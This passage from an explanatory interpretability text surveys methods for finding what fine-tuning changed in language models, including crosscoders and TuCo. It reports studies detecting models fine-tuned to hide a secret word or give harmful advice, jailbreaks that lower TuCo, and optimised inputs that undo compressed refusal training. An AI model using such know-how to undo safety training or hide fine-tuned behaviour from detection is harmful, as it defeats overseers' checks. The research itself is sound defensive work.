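If the primary set is unknown, the search for redundancy grows quickly with the number of heads ablated together. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 sets of three and about 17 million sets of four. Measuring every pairwise interaction in two such models takes 20,882 runs per prompt, including the single ablations and the intact runs.

Knowing the primary set greatly reduces the number of runs the search needs. With three primary heads, the conditional test takes 568 runs per prompt across both models, about 1/37 as many as testing every pair.

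A researcher who doesn't know the primary set could begin by ablating pairs of whole attention layers. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, which form 66 pairs, and any two layers contain 144 pairs of heads with one head from each. Testing all pairs of layers and then the heads in the most redundant pair would take 210 joint ablations, compared with 10,296 for every pair of heads. However, dependence between other heads in the same layers can hide a redundancy between two heads, and removing whole attention layers may damage the model too much for the result to be meaningful.

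Testing candidates singly and in pairs takes fewer hybrids than an exhaustive search, as long as there are few candidates. Grafting and reverting each of ten candidates takes 20 hybrids, and testing all pairs both ways takes another 90. Testing every combination of the ten takes $2^{10}=1{,}024$ hybrids.

### Comparing activations directly

Comparing the two models' activations doesn't require identifying a circuit first, and it can find some changes that ablation misses. In the two-path example, when both paths are active, subtracting one model's activations from the other's shows the change at B.

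*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows how much information such a subtraction can contain. The method runs both models on 10,000 pieces of unrelated text and averages the difference in the middle layer's residual stream at each of the first five tokens. It then translates these averages into words, and adds them to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model writes. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary", and the text the model wrote was about cakes.

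The experiments covered 33 models, each fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity. A language-model agent given these results was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. But mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces. A weak activation difference is therefore poor evidence that training changed little, especially when the training data were varied.

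A crosscoder looks for more specific differences. It learns a set of features that the two models share, and represents each pair of activations by a short list $z$ of active features. It then reconstructs each model's activation with a separate matrix:

$$\hat x_{\text{base}}=W_{\text{base}}\,z,\qquad \hat x_{\text{ft}}=W_{\text{ft}}\,z.$$

Column $i$ of each matrix is the direction $d_i$ in which feature $i$ points in that model. The ratio

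$$\frac{\|d_i^{\text{ft}}\|}{\|d_i^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_i^{\text{ft}}\|}$$

is near 0.5 if both models use the feature equally and near 1 if only the fine-tuned model uses it.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, explain why ordinary crosscoders tend to miss narrow fine-tuning. Only a few features can be active at once, and training favours those that reduce the reconstruction error most. These are common features that both models share, so a small, rare difference seldom gets a place. Kassem and colleagues reserve some features for differences, $z_\Delta$, and add the penalty

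$$\big\|(x_{\text{ft}}-x_{\text{base}})-(W_{\text{ft}}-W_{\text{base}})\,z_\Delta\big\|^2,$$

where the difference matrix uses only the reserved columns. The crosscoder now has to explain the difference itself, however little it matters to the overall reconstruction.

Kassem and colleagues tested their method on ten models fine-tuned to believe false facts, give harmful advice, hide a secret word or like cats. In all ten, it found a feature that matched the training and could influence the behaviour. An earlier method that sets aside shared features succeeded on six, and a single ordinary crosscoder succeeded on four or five (the paper gives both counts). To check for false discoveries, they also applied their method to two identical copies of a model, and every reserved feature had a ratio between 0.492 and 0.506. This was an easy test because identical models have identical activations,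 so there was no difference to explain. A harder test would use a placebo model, which differs from the base for irrelevant reasons.

Adding one of these features to the base model often produced the fine-tuned behaviour. Adding the baking feature, for example, made the base model endorse a false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. But adding a feature doesn't show which weights fine-tuning changed to produce the signal, just as forcing B's activation to 1 doesn't in the two-path example. Kassem and colleagues also examined only one layer per model, usually a middle one. A difference at that layer may come from any earlier layer, and changes in later layers don't appear.

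*TuCo*, which avoids inherited differences by giving both versions of each layer the same input, also provides a score for a whole prompt. If $x_l$ is the fine-tuned model's residual stream entering layer $l$, and $f_0$ and $f_1$ are what the two versions of that layer add to it, the measure sums over layers at the last token:

$$p=\sum_l f_0(x_l),\quad q=\sum_l\big[f_1(x_l)-f_0(x_l)\big],\quad \text{TuCo}=\frac{\|q\|}{\|p\|+\|q\|}.$$

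Tuning Contribution (TuCo) lies between 0, if fine-tuning added nothing overall, and 1. Three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, lowered TuCo in seven open models. TuCo was also lower when the attack succeeded than when it failed. In a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, it predicted whether an attack would succeed with an AUC of 0.87.

The separate terms $f_1(x_l)-f_0(x_l)$ are more useful than the sum for locating a change, because one number per prompt can't show where the change is, and changes in different layers can cancel. In the invented pair with P removed, the term should be large at E and near zero at Q, because Q produces nearly the same output from the same input in both models. Calculating these terms takes only about as much compute as running both models once, so they can be used to choose candidates for grafting.

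None of these methods, including TuCo, can find the silent backup in an intact run, because path B outputs $w(s-a)=0$ whether $w$ is 0 or 1. If the researcher ablates A in both models before comparing activations, B outputs 0 in the base model and 1 in the fine-tuned one. Activation comparisons, like ablation tests, therefore benefit from being repeated with the primary components removed.

### Training a change into a known place

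An engineer can restrict where training may leave a change, rather than search for the change afterwards. In *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, Lin, He and colleagues (2026) start with an ordinary fine-tuned model and compress its weight change $\Delta W$ into a "carrier". The compressed model has the same form as a graft, with a mask that switches off whole rows and columns of $\Delta W$. Panigrahi and colleagues left the fine-tuned weights fixed and learned only the mask, whereas Lin and colleagues continue to train $\Delta W$ as the mask shrinks. They minimise the number of rows and columns left on while keeping the task loss below a limit.

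Four chat models were fine-tuned to answer "I don't know" to everything, to refuse harmful requests, or to write like Shakespeare. In an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, ordinary fine-tuning raised the refusal rate from 47.5% to 100%. The rate was still 96.5% after compression to 81% sparsity, meaning 81% of the mask was off. Shakespearean style was harder to compress, with sparsity reaching only 30% to 55% across the four models, and the DeepSeek model's style score fell from 1.73 to 0.98 out of 5.

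When Lin and colleagues learned only the mask for the refusal task and kept the weight change $\Delta W$ fixed, sparsity reached only 28% to 34%. Training $\Delta W$ further must therefore have reorganised the change. A carrier shows where the behaviour's weight changes are after this further training, but not where ordinary fine-tuning had put them. Its size also depends on how much the loss is allowed to rise. In a small Qwen model, raising this limit from 0.05% to 10% increased sparsity from 72% to 91%.

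Lin and colleagues call the carrier necessary by construction, because switching off the whole carrier restores the base model. Switching off the complete weight change in any fine-tuned model does the same, so this doesn't show that every part of the carrier is needed. Two parts could still duplicate each other, which graft and revert tests inside the carrier would check. The carrier also isn't always necessary for the behaviour. The Vicuna base model already refused 76.5% of harmful requests, and training raised this to 99%.

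Concentrating a behaviour also makes it easier to undo. Lin and colleagues optimised inputs that moved the compressed models back towards the base model. The same procedure did not bring ordinary fine-tuned models as close. They warn that this could weaken safety training, and suggest keeping the weight change spread out or not releasing compressed models.

### Weight-sparse models

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues try to make the whole network easier to trace. During training, they keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. About one weight in a thousand remains in the sparsest models, so each neuron has few connections.

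They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that reached a target loss when every other node was fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same pretraining loss. The one for quotation marks had 12 nodes and 9 connections. Deleting a circuit from the full model severely damaged performance on the task, which is good evidence that no complete backup remained outside the circuit.

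A small, readable circuit can still solve the task differently from the full model, because pruning only keeps nodes that solve it together. This may have happened with the three-edge path through head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. For instance, if pruning removes the nodes that control where a head attends, the head spreads its attention evenly. The circuit can still work if only the relevant words carry information for the head to copy, although the full model uses attention to find those words. Normalisation can also magnify a weak signal once pruning has removed most of the others.

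Gao and colleagues acknowledge that replacing nodes with averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness. They think full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other inputs that are equivalent under the proposed explanation and checks that the behaviour stays the same. They have stronger evidence for one circuit, which determines how many brackets should close a list. It averages a signal from opening brackets over the whole text, so a long list should dilute the signal and cause errors. As predicted, the full model often failed to close long nested lists correctly.

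The bracket circuit also shows that sparse training does not eliminate redundancy. In a few places, Gao and colleagues removed redundant components by hand and rescaled the remaining ones to compensate. They think this redundancy is probably harmless, and it may well be for explaining a single model. In a comparison before and after fine-tuning, however, the removed duplicate could be the part that fine-tuning changed.

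Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect to train frontier models this way. Instead, they train a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed the change through a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. One could in principle connect a base model and its fine-tuned version to the same sparse model and compare them there. But errors in the bridges could look like effects of fine-tuning, so this comparison would also need a placebo model.
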